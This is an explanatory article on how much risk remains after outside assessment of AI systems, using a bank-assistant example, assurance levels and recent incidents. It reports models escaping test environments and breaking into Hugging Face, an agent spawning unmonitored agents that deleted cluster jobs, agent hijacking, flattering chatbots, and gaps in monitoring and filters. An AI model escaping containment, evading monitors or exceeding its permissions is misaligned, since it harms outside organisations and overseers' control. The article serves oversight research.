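# How much risk remains after third-party assessment of AI systems

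## What is residual risk, and what counts as third-party oversight?

In third-party assessment of AI, a body that neither built nor bought an AI system examines the system or the company that develops it. Assessors include small non-profits that probe new models for dangerous abilities, firms that issue certificates, and institutes run by some governments. Most have worked from the outside, on public products or on a model that the developer let them query for a while, but this has started to change. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, have committed to giving outsiders access close to an employee's.

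Residual risk is the engineering term for the danger that remains once precautions are in place. No assessment brings it to zero, so a favourable result always leaves open how much risk remains.

### Risk before and after an assessment

*Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. ISO and IEC, two international federations of national standards bodies, published it as advice for people who write product standards. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk in much the same way, as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

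Neither definition requires multiplication, but multiplying is the simplest way to combine the two. Do it for each kind of harm, add up the results, and the sum is the expected harm:

expected harm = number of uses × (p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …)

Here each p is the probability of one kind of harm in a single use, and each s is its severity.

Suppose a developer sells a retail bank an AI assistant that chats with customers, resets their passwords and makes payments from their accounts. The assistant handles a million conversations a year, and only two things go wrong. Sometimes a fraudster talks it into handing over a customer's account, which costs 5,000 dollars each time. It also sometimes misunderstands an honest customer and pays the wrong person, which costs 200 dollars each time. The figures are illustrative.

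| Situation | Account takeovers a year | Mistaken payments a year | Expected harm a year (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 400 | 2,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Developer's safeguards only | 80 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Developer's safeguards, outside assessment and a repair | 50 | 500 | 350,000 |

The 500,000 dollars is the baseline risk, the expected harm from a deployment with the developer's own safeguards and no outside assessment. The 350,000 is the residual risk, the expected harm that remains after the safeguards, the assessment and the response to it. In this example, the assessor found that the assistant would accept a forged confirmation message pasted into the chat, and the developer fixed the flaw. The 30% drop comes from that fix, so if the developer had not acted on the report, the risk would still be 500,000 dollars.

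Standards writers use "residual risk" a little more loosely. ISO/IEC defines it as the risk remaining after any risk reduction measures, so the 500,000 would qualify too. A figure for residual risk also depends on whose measures are counted, and is close to meaningless without a list of them. Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online vocabulary, distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user has added its own. If the bank caps every payment at 100 dollars, the expected harm falls again, even though no assessor is involved.

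Safeguards can also work at different points. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the bank, exposure depends on how many fraudsters reach the assistant, occurrence depends on whether the trick works, and the chance of limiting the damage depends on whether staff can reverse the payment by the next morning. A test of the model alone provides evidence mostly about whether the trick works.

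Expected harm is a convenient measure, but it doesn't distinguish rare disasters from frequent small losses. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $350 million disaster has the same expected harm as the bank's steady fraud losses, though few people would treat the two alike. The probabilities are also guesses for most AI systems. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, and that failing to measure a risk properly doesn't show that it is either high or low. Definitions of harm also differ. ISO/IEC count injury to health and damage to property or the environment, while NIST includes threats to civil liberties, so a leak of customers' bank statements fits more easily under NIST's definition.

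ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective wherever it adds nothing, because people tend to hear a promise of no risk at all. In their usage, a safe product protects people from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Every product keeps some residual risk. Which risks are tolerable depends on society's current values, and who makes that judgement for AI, by law or by default, is a separate dispute.

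### Who does the assessing

The developer examines the bank's assistant first. Its staff know the system best and can inspect any part of it, but they work for a company that wants to release it. The bank may run its own checks before it signs, but it sees only what the developer chooses to show, and it has more reason to protect its own customers than anyone else's. A third party does not share the developer's interest in releasing the system or the bank's particular interest in its own customers.

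Outside assessors usually have less information as well. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a company's statements about itself draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but lack the access they need to judge the risk. Most recent proposals for AI oversight are attempts to combine credibility with inside access. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outsiders can offer a wider range of expertise and approaches than one company's staff. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, makes a more modest case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which reflects its members' practice. It holds that outside work can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them. In the process it describes, the developer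 still decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Third parties vary in how independent they are of the developer. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible auditors into the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of the developer, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors and academics. An evaluator whom the developer pays for a month meets the basic definition of a third party, because it neither built nor bought the system. It might not meet the stricter definition in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), which would rule out assessors that have other significant business with frontier AI companies.

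Third-party assessors also play different roles. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions. An assessor may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. It may test the same safety claim with its own methods. Or it may provide expertise the developer lacks, for example by designing a biology test for a developer with no biologists. Providing expertise is useful, but it is closer to contracting than to oversight, since nobody is checking a claim. "External testing" in a press release could refer to any of the three.

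### Evaluation, audit, certificate, embedded assessment

Writers in this field use terms loosely. Stein and colleagues use "audit" broadly to cover evaluations, inspections and monitoring, while Brundage and colleagues reserve it for something narrower. Readers of an assessment need to know what the assessor examined and what kind of conclusion they reached.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. The assessor gives the model tasks, often hostile ones, and scores the output. An evaluation of the bank's assistant might show that one version gave way to 3 of 200 scripted fraud attempts (an illustrative figure). That result covers only that version, those scripts and the settings used that day. It doesn't show whether the scripts resemble what real fraudsters try, which is a serious gap because tests often fail to measure what their designers want. The Frontier Model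 Forum gives the example of hacking exercises, where a reviewer has to ask whether a high score reflects real offensive ability or skill at solving puzzles.

An auditor gathers evidence on whether the facts match a claim or a standard. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Stein and colleagues divide the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and note that different bodies can carry out different steps. An audit of the bank's assistant might conclude that the developer ran every test its own policy requires before release. If the policy is weak, that conclusion can be true even though the assistant leaks information.

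Certification turns a result of this kind into a formal statement that a product or organisation met a named standard at a given time. In AI the name that comes up most in this connection is ISO/IEC 42001, and people easily misread what it covers. It is a standard for management systems. ISO/IEC, in *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), define such a system as the interacting elements of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them, in providing, developing or using AI. That is what the certifier examines: whether the company has assigned responsibilities, has a procedure for managing risks, and so on. (The certifier is an outside firm; ISO issues no certificates itself.)

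The bank's supplier could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its assistant hands accounts to anyone with a forged confirmation message. The certificate would mean that the company has a working process for handling risks of this sort, but not that the process caught this one. Product approval assesses the assistant itself, under ISO/IEC 17065 for product certification and ISO/IEC 17030 for any mark of conformity on the product. A product scheme may draw on the management certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice, but only as one input among others. AIQI draws a similar distinction in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* between the standard, which focuses on organisational practices, and the EU AI Act, which targets individual AI systems and emphasises product safety.

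In embedded assessment, the newest arrangement, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The term describes the assessor's access, which may be used to run evaluations, audit a claim or investigate an accident. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes organizing the whole assessment around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. Embedded assessors can see things that outside queries can't reveal, such as whether anyone reads the alerts when an AI agent inside the company misbehaves.

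Charnock and colleagues describe the first two cases. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators worked on site but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. How much assessors can see evidently depends a good deal on the terms of access.

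### The AI Assurance Levels

None of these labels shows how thorough the assessment was. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusion. The main difference at higher levels is that the auditor has to take less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the assessor takes on trust | What can still escape it |
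|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of the model's internals, logs, incident records, staff interviews | That the areas it sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | Problems in areas it did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
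| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Evasion techniques that even well-resourced designers have never thought of |

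Brundage and colleagues give example conclusions that show how the levels differ. At AAL-1, the assessor reports only that it found no evidence, in three weeks of queries, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the assessor has reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, the assessor can state that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place, because it has accounted for the company's computing power.

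Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they judged that AAL-1 was achievable and that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year with some investment. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible, but tentatively expect AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if substantial investment arrives soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are 300,000 to 600,000 dollars for an AAL-1 engagement, more than a million for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels.

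Higher levels on the scale bring more certainty and also cover more of the company, from a single system at AAL-1 to practically everything at AAL-3. The wider scope is partly meant to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which someone examines one piece correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. But certainty and scope need not increase together in real assessments. METR's three weeks at Anthropic combined unusually deep access with a very narrow target, and it is hard to say which level that should earn.

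A higher AAL also does not mean that less risk remains. Suppose an AAL-1 assessor estimates one bank's residual risk at 350,000 dollars a year but cannot rule out 3 million, while an AAL-3 team estimates a second bank's at 2 million, give or take 100,000 (these figures are also illustrative). The second assessment has the higher level, but on the best available estimates the second bank's assistant does nearly six times the harm. Deeper examination may well reduce risk by leading to more repairs, but that depends on what developers do with the findings, which the level does not measure. Brundage and colleagues state that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Their own examples are mostly favourable because the auditor works with the company, which can fix problems before anyone publishes the result.

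## Why does outside assessment lower risk without removing it?

An assessment changes what people know. As with the bank's assistant, it lowers risk only when somebody acts differently because of the report or because they expected one.

Outside assessment can lower risk in four ways. The developer may repair the flaws that the assessor found, which makes harm less likely in each use. Developers may also take more care in the first place because they expect outsiders to look, which has the same effect. The developer or a government may stop the release or limit it to fewer users, so the system is used less. Customers, insurers and regulators may also act on the findings themselves, and a customer's precautions, such as a bank's cap on payments, can reduce the harm from each failure. None of these responses is automatic, and people may also respond to a favorable report by using the system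 more.

### What people do with a report

OpenAI says testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, got past its systems' protections by combining ordinary software vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which planted text diverts an AI agent from its user's task. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Software flaws are well suited to this kind of repair because testers can hand over a working attack and the developer can check that it no longer works. Experts at the AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, also work with developers to find vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes' tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed.

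A government can also ask a developer to hold a model back. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. This was the first such request to an American AI company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The general release came about two weeks after news of the request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, but Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) does not list them. It is therefore hard to tell whether the delay made the model safer.

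A delay by itself prevents only the harm that would have happened during the delay. If the bank's assistant started three months late, the bank would avoid about $125,000 of the year's $500,000 in expected losses. Losses would then begin at the expected rate unless the developer had used the time for repairs. Customers would also spend those months banking some other way, which also involves fraud and mistakes.

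Developers sometimes reach the same conclusion as outside assessors on their own. In May 2025, Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic released a later version and said that its own staff had already seen much the same behaviour in the early one. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its own researchers' concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Such decisions are part of the developer's own safeguards, so the baseline risk already accounts for them. Outside assessment should be credited only with preventing harm that would have happened without it, which may be a small part of the improvement in Claude Opus 4.

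The third route, extra care, works before the assessor arrives. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who anticipate an independent review may invest earlier in stronger protections. This is plausible, but they do not measure it. The effect also depends on what the developer knows about the test. A developer that expects questions about fraud but not about mistaken payments has a reason to move staff onto fraud and neglect mistaken payments.

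Customers and insurers can act even when the developer doesn't. Some insurers currently exclude harms from AI altogether, and Brundage and colleagues expect that audits would let them offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. The bank's insurer might read that the assistant falls for forged messages and refuse to cover account takeovers until the bank adds a second check. The insurer can do this only if the findings reach it in a form it can use. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even rigorous tests can mislead when reported selectively, and that developers have a strong interest in favourable results. It proposes a standard checklist for every published audit, covering, among other things, who did the work, what they examined and what access they had.

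### The arithmetic of repair

Repair is the easiest route to put into numbers. Five things have to go right, and the reduction is their product:

share of baseline risk removed = coverage × detection rate × share of findings acted on × effectiveness of the fix × share of the fix that lasts

Coverage is the share of the baseline risk that comes from things the assessment examined, and the detection rate is the probability that the assessor finds a serious flaw within that scope. Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements, that the five values are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

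0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15

The assessment removes about 15% of the baseline risk, which for the bank is roughly 76,000 dollars a year out of 500,000. None of the five values looks disastrous alone, but the losses compound. In the earlier example a single repair cut the bank's risk by 30%, but there the assessor found the flaw and the developer fixed it. The 15% is an average over all possible outcomes of an assessment, including many in which nothing changes.

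| Factor | Illustrative value | In the bank's case | Total reduction if this factor alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.7 | 70% of expected losses come from features the assessor examined | 22% |
| Detection rate | 0.6 | The assessor finds a serious flaw in those features six times in ten | 25% |
| Share acted on | 0.5 | The developer tries to fix half of what it hears about | 30% |
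| Effectiveness of the fix | 0.8 | A typical fix stops 80% of the losses from that flaw | 19% |
| Share that lasts | 0.9 | Later updates undo a tenth of the benefit | 17% |

With these values, the developer's response has the most room to improve. If the developer acts on every finding, the assessment removes about 30% of the risk, twice as much as before, without any improvement in testing.

Coverage limits how much an assessment can reduce risk. Even if the assessor found every flaw in scope and the developer fixed each one completely and permanently, risk would fall by 70%, because the remaining 30% comes from things nobody examined. The bank would still expect to lose 150,000 dollars a year. Hiring more assessors to examine the same features would not raise that limit.

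The formula is exact as long as each factor is a share of risk and takes the previous steps as given. One factor is the share of the risk in scope that the assessor found, the next is the share of that found risk that the developer acted on, and so on. In practice, people are likely to take average detection and response rates from different sources and multiply them as though they were independent, which can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose half the risk in scope comes from obvious flaws, which the assessor finds 90% of the time, and half from subtle flaws, which it finds 30% of the time, so the average detection rate is still 0.6. Suppose also that the developer acts on 90% of reports about obvious flaws, which are easy to fix, and 10% of reports about subtle ones, so the average response rate is still 0.5. Most findings are now about flaws the developer is willing to fix, and the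 assessment removes about 21% of the risk. If the two response rates are swapped, perhaps because the developer already knew about the obvious flaws and had decided to live with them, the figure drops to 9%.

Counting findings instead of weighting them by risk causes a similar error. A developer that fixes nine of ten reported flaws seems to have a response rate of 0.9, but if the tenth flaw carries most of the risk, the correct rate is below 0.5.

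A single fix can reduce risk more than it appears to if an attack depends on several flaws. CAISI's attack on OpenAI's systems needed several weaknesses at once, so fixing one might have been enough to stop it. But when forged confirmations stop working, some fraudsters will try a different trick, so a fix that perfectly blocks the original attack may prevent only part of the loss.

The factors are probably correlated across companies too. A developer that restricts what the assessor may see is unlikely to be the quickest to act on the report. Industry averages would then understate how much assessment lowers risk at conscientious developers and overstate it at reluctant ones, where the need may be greatest.

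### Deterrence and false reassurance

Suppose the prospect of an assessment makes the developer careful enough to cut the risk by 5% before the assessor arrives. This figure is illustrative as well. The repairs then remove 15% of what is left:

0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81

Risk per use falls by about 19%. This is a slight overestimate, because the flaws a careful developer removes first are likely to be ones an assessor would have found anyway, so the effects of the developer's care and the outside assessment overlap.

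A favourable report may also persuade the bank to offer the assistant to more customers. If use rises by 20%, the total becomes:

0.81 × 1.2 ≈ 0.97

The bank's total expected losses fall by only about 3%, from 500,000 dollars to about 484,000, because use grows from a million conversations to 1.2 million. If use grew by more than about 24%, they would be higher than with no assessment.

Growth in use isn't necessarily bad. Brundage and colleagues count wider adoption among the main benefits of auditing, and in the example each conversation is safer than before. False reassurance is whatever extra use or relaxed caution the evidence does not justify. Relaxed caution may well be the more dangerous of the two. If the bank took its supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that the assistant resists fraud, and stopped checking large payments, the harm from each conversation could rise as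 well as the number of conversations.

Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as much more modest. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, discusses a worse possibility called audit washing, in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. One of its examples is Local Law 144, New York City's law on AI hiring tools, which an audit can apparently satisfy while giving an incomplete picture of whether the tool is biased.

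### Do labels make people trust AI more?

The 20% rise in use was an assumption. Several experiments have tested whether labels and certificates change what people think of an AI system, and some have also tested whether they change behavior.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to use AI systems in imaginary settings, such as medical diagnosis or music recommendation. Participants then learned about a certification label and rated the same systems again as if each had earned it. Willingness rose from 52.9 to 61.3 in high-stakes settings and from 71.5 to 76.2 in low-stakes ones.

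Those increases may overstate the label's effect. Everyone rated the systems before and after seeing the label, and no comparison group rated them twice without it, so some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Another concern is that the label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but not how often the AI gets things right. In separate interviews with twelve people, some worried that such a label could lead to "blind trust".

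An experiment with separate groups found that certification had much less effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) told 520 people online to imagine that they had inherited 100,000 euros and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group got an AI adviser with no information about quality checks, and another got the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars. The remaining groups got either an AI adviser with mathematically proven properties or a human adviser. Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 without the certificate and 3.06 with it. The average investment was 51,673 euros without the certificate and 54,454 with it, a difference well within the range of chance.

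This result does not rule out an effect on use. Judging by the spread of answers that Tausch and colleagues report, the true effect of the certificate could be anything from roughly 9% less money to 20% more. Participants also read a warning that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. People may not care much about certificates, or the warning may have kept them from relying on this one. A bare logo on a website might have had more effect. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which online shoppers who saw a seal vouching for a shop's business and security practices came to expect better products from it.

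Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested labels that could show poor ratings as well as good ones. A hundred people judged fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label and some with none. Participants knew that the colours reflected seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI, but were not told what a product had to do to earn green. Better colours still raised trust, acceptance and intention to use. Participants rated unlabelled products about as highly as those with a yellow light. If only successful products display a certificate, people may therefore give products that failed or never applied the benefit of the doubt.

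In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that flattered them. Labels that warned of the flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. A caveat in an assessor's report could fail in the same way, making readers more sceptical without changing what they do.

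Together, these experiments make it likely that consumers get some false reassurance, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much. The assumed 20% is at the upper end of what the investment experiment allows. The experiments are a poor guide to how a bank chooses a supplier, because its staff can read the full report, and its decision may depend more on whether its insurer or regulator accepts the certificate than on whether its staff trust it.

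### Who has to prove what

Some people who campaign against extinction risk from AI have a more basic objection to evaluation regimes. They point out that leading researchers have warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, but disagree widely about how likely that is and when it might happen. Given this uncertainty, they argue, a company that wants to continue should have to prove that its work will not end in disaster. Under evaluation regimes, in their view, development instead continues by default, and a model is released unless outsiders with limited time and access show that it is dangerous. The campaigners add that assessors need the companies' goodwill to get access, and that the money and talent spent on testing could have gone into campaigning for binding laws.

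The AI Security Institute, one of the main producers of AI evaluations, judges in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science is too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A company that releases a model because its evaluations found no problems is therefore relying on evidence that the institute does not regard as proof of safety.

Defenders of assessment can answer that the burden of proof depends on the rule attached to a test, and that the same test can be used under opposite rules. The law could require the developer to argue that its model is safe enough, let the assessor challenge that argument, and delay the release until the developer has answered the assessor's doubts. Drug regulation moved in this direction. Brundage and colleagues recall that medicines had to be approved before sale after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more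 than a hundred people, and that the thalidomide tragedy later led to requirements to show that a drug works. Such a law could draw on Apollo Research's proposal to organise embedded assessments around the developer's safety claims, and on the capability thresholds that the AI Security Institute is working on, which would set in advance the test results that should trigger action. It would also need people who already know how to run the tests.

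The effect of gaps in an assessment depends on who has the burden of proof. In the worked example, 30% of the risk lies outside the scope and the assessor misses 40% of the rest, so 58% of the baseline risk goes undetected. All of that risk goes into use if outsiders have to prove danger, whereas a developer that has to demonstrate safety must at least account for the unexamined 30% before release.

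The objection is largely right about American practice in 2026. During the GPT-5.6 episode, a White House official told Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and cited a June executive order that bars mandatory licensing. Governments do now sometimes hold models back. GPT-5.6 was delayed, and the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced both off the market. But Axios describes access to such models as negotiated case by case, which is very different from a rule that makes a test result decisive.

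The objection is weaker as an argument against assessment itself. If every assessor closed tomorrow, the law would still let companies release their models, and everyone would know less about them. The objection works only if assessment makes stricter laws less likely, either by falsely reassuring politicians or by occupying people who would otherwise campaign for those laws. This could be happening, but experiments on consumer labels cannot show whether it is.

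The defenders' answer is also difficult to apply, because a duty to demonstrate safety requires a way to do so, and the AI Security Institute itself says evaluations do not yet provide one. Until they do, a strict government would have to block some releases, while a lenient one would probably accept whatever tests exist, which would restore the old default in practice. A strict duty would be hard to justify for the bank's assistant, because the losses are modest and the bank can refund its customers. But if a model could contribute to a catastrophe, a wrongful release would do far more harm than a wrongful delay, so the campaigners are right that the developer should carry the burden of demonstrating safety.

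## What does a favourable assessment leave uncovered, and how soon does it go out of date?

In the worked example, the assessment and the repairs that followed removed about 76,000 dollars of the bank's 500,000 in expected yearly losses. The other 424,000 remained for several different reasons, and better testing would help with only some of them. The same illustrative figures break down like this:

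| What remains | In the bank's case | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Risks nobody examined | Losses from features outside the assessor's scope | 150,000 |
| Flaws the assessor missed | Losses from undetected flaws in the features it did examine | 140,000 |
| Flaws found but not fixed | Findings that the developer ignored or only partly repaired | 126,000 |
| Risks that arise later | Repairs that later updates undo | 8,000 |
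| Risks the assessment creates | None assumed so far | 0 |

The estimates for later risks and for risks created by the assessment are almost certainly too low, because the formula behind them assumes that the assistant never gains a new feature and that testing it cannot hurt anyone.

There are recent examples of each kind. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on one large body of traffic, which the company's own risk assessment had left out. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and later acknowledged that it had missed a set that included a break-in. By August it had patched only some of the vulnerabilities that METR had found in its monitoring, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Britain's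 AI Security Institute (AISI) had long accepted the risk of giving models open internet access during tests, and concedes in its *Incident Report* that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Several models also broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests they were taking.

### What a test of the finished model leaves out

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, the version that the developer was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of that version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The dates support this. OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI says earlier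 signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The break-in came weeks later, before an evaluator waiting for the finished model could have tested it.

Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator. The argument about timing still holds, but it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own staff had full access, and the company still missed and failed to act on several warning signs, as Sabin reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). An embedded evaluator would have helped only if it had noticed the signs and persuaded someone with the power to stop the test to do so.

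Developers also use their models internally, often long before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. Apollo Research worries that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. A more mundane incident has already happened at Anthropic, where an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that nobody was monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. ai.rud.is notes that the company found out through the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

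An assessor who tests the model also learns little about the company's practices. Anthropic has automated monitors that read its internal AI traffic, but the share they read ranges from everything, for some kinds of traffic, down to one exchange in 5,000. The cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems fell into a category where the monitor sampled about one in 500. An assessor could find that the monitor recognises bad behaviour very well and still misjudge how much bad behaviour the company would notice.

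A favourable assessment may also leave out the customer's setting. The developer of the bank's assistant may have tested it with a payment limit and a fraud team that answers alerts within minutes. The bank may connect it to an old payments system that has no limit, and its fraud team may go home at six. The model is the same, but each successful trick costs more at the bank. Only an assessment of the bank's own arrangements would find this, and a developer's assessor has no obvious right to carry one out.

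An assessor can correctly judge every threat on a developer's list and still miss a harm that isn't on it, and this is the hardest gap to close. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers four threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. It has no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive hacking. Yet ai.rud.is calls hacking the largest single driver of change in the document, because hacking incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment from very low to low. Listed threats can also be defined narrowly. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the misalignment scenario covers deliberate harm but excludes sloppy work and honest mistakes, although much of what went wrong at OpenAI was incidental damage by models doing something else.

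### A safeguard that did not run

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are classifiers, programs that read a conversation and block it if it seems to help someone build such a weapon. The company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but its *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that until April 2026 the filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors lacked the means to screen out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have caught.

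Most kinds of assessment would probably have missed this gap. Someone who asked the public product for weapons advice would have found that the filter worked. An auditor who asked whether the company had a filter, a policy for it and staff in charge of it would have been told that it had all three. An auditor who read the log of suspicious conversations would have found none from the feedback platforms, just as if the contractors had behaved well. To find the gap, somebody had to list every route by which people could reach the model and try a forbidden request through each one.

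Anthropic later had one of its models read every message sent during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in breaking the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. The review is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, though it depends heavily on one model's first reading. It is weaker evidence that the risk was low at the time, since Anthropic also writes that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

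Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the gap was open, and rated the risk as very low. It has since corrected the rating to low, explaining that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

An outside reviewer of the February report would probably have missed what it left out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who work only from a report can challenge its reasoning, but they have little chance of discovering a platform it omits. Working inside the company doesn't guarantee finding such a gap either. In February and March, when the filters had been off for the contractors for most of a year, METR's employee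 was attacking Anthropic's monitoring, which is a different safeguard.

Finding one such gap should also raise the estimate of how many remain. Anthropic itself now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In the bank example, an assessor who estimated that 30% of the risk was unexamined and then happened to find a large unexamined feature should raise that estimate, even after someone has fixed the feature.

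### How a conclusion goes out of date

Every conclusion about an AI system applies to a specific version, set of tools and group of users, and to the attacks known at the time of the assessment. Any of these can change without the assessor knowing.

Suppose the developer lets the bank's assistant grant small loans six months after the assessment, and this adds 100,000 dollars to the expected yearly losses (an illustrative figure). The baseline risk rises from 500,000 to 600,000 dollars. The assessor examined features that account for 350,000 of it, so coverage falls from 70% to 58%, even though the assessor's work is no worse. New users can have a similar effect. If the bank opens the assistant to business customers, the same trick empties larger accounts. And if someone posts a new trick on a fraud forum, a takeover becomes more likely even though the assistant, the bank and the customers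 stay the same.

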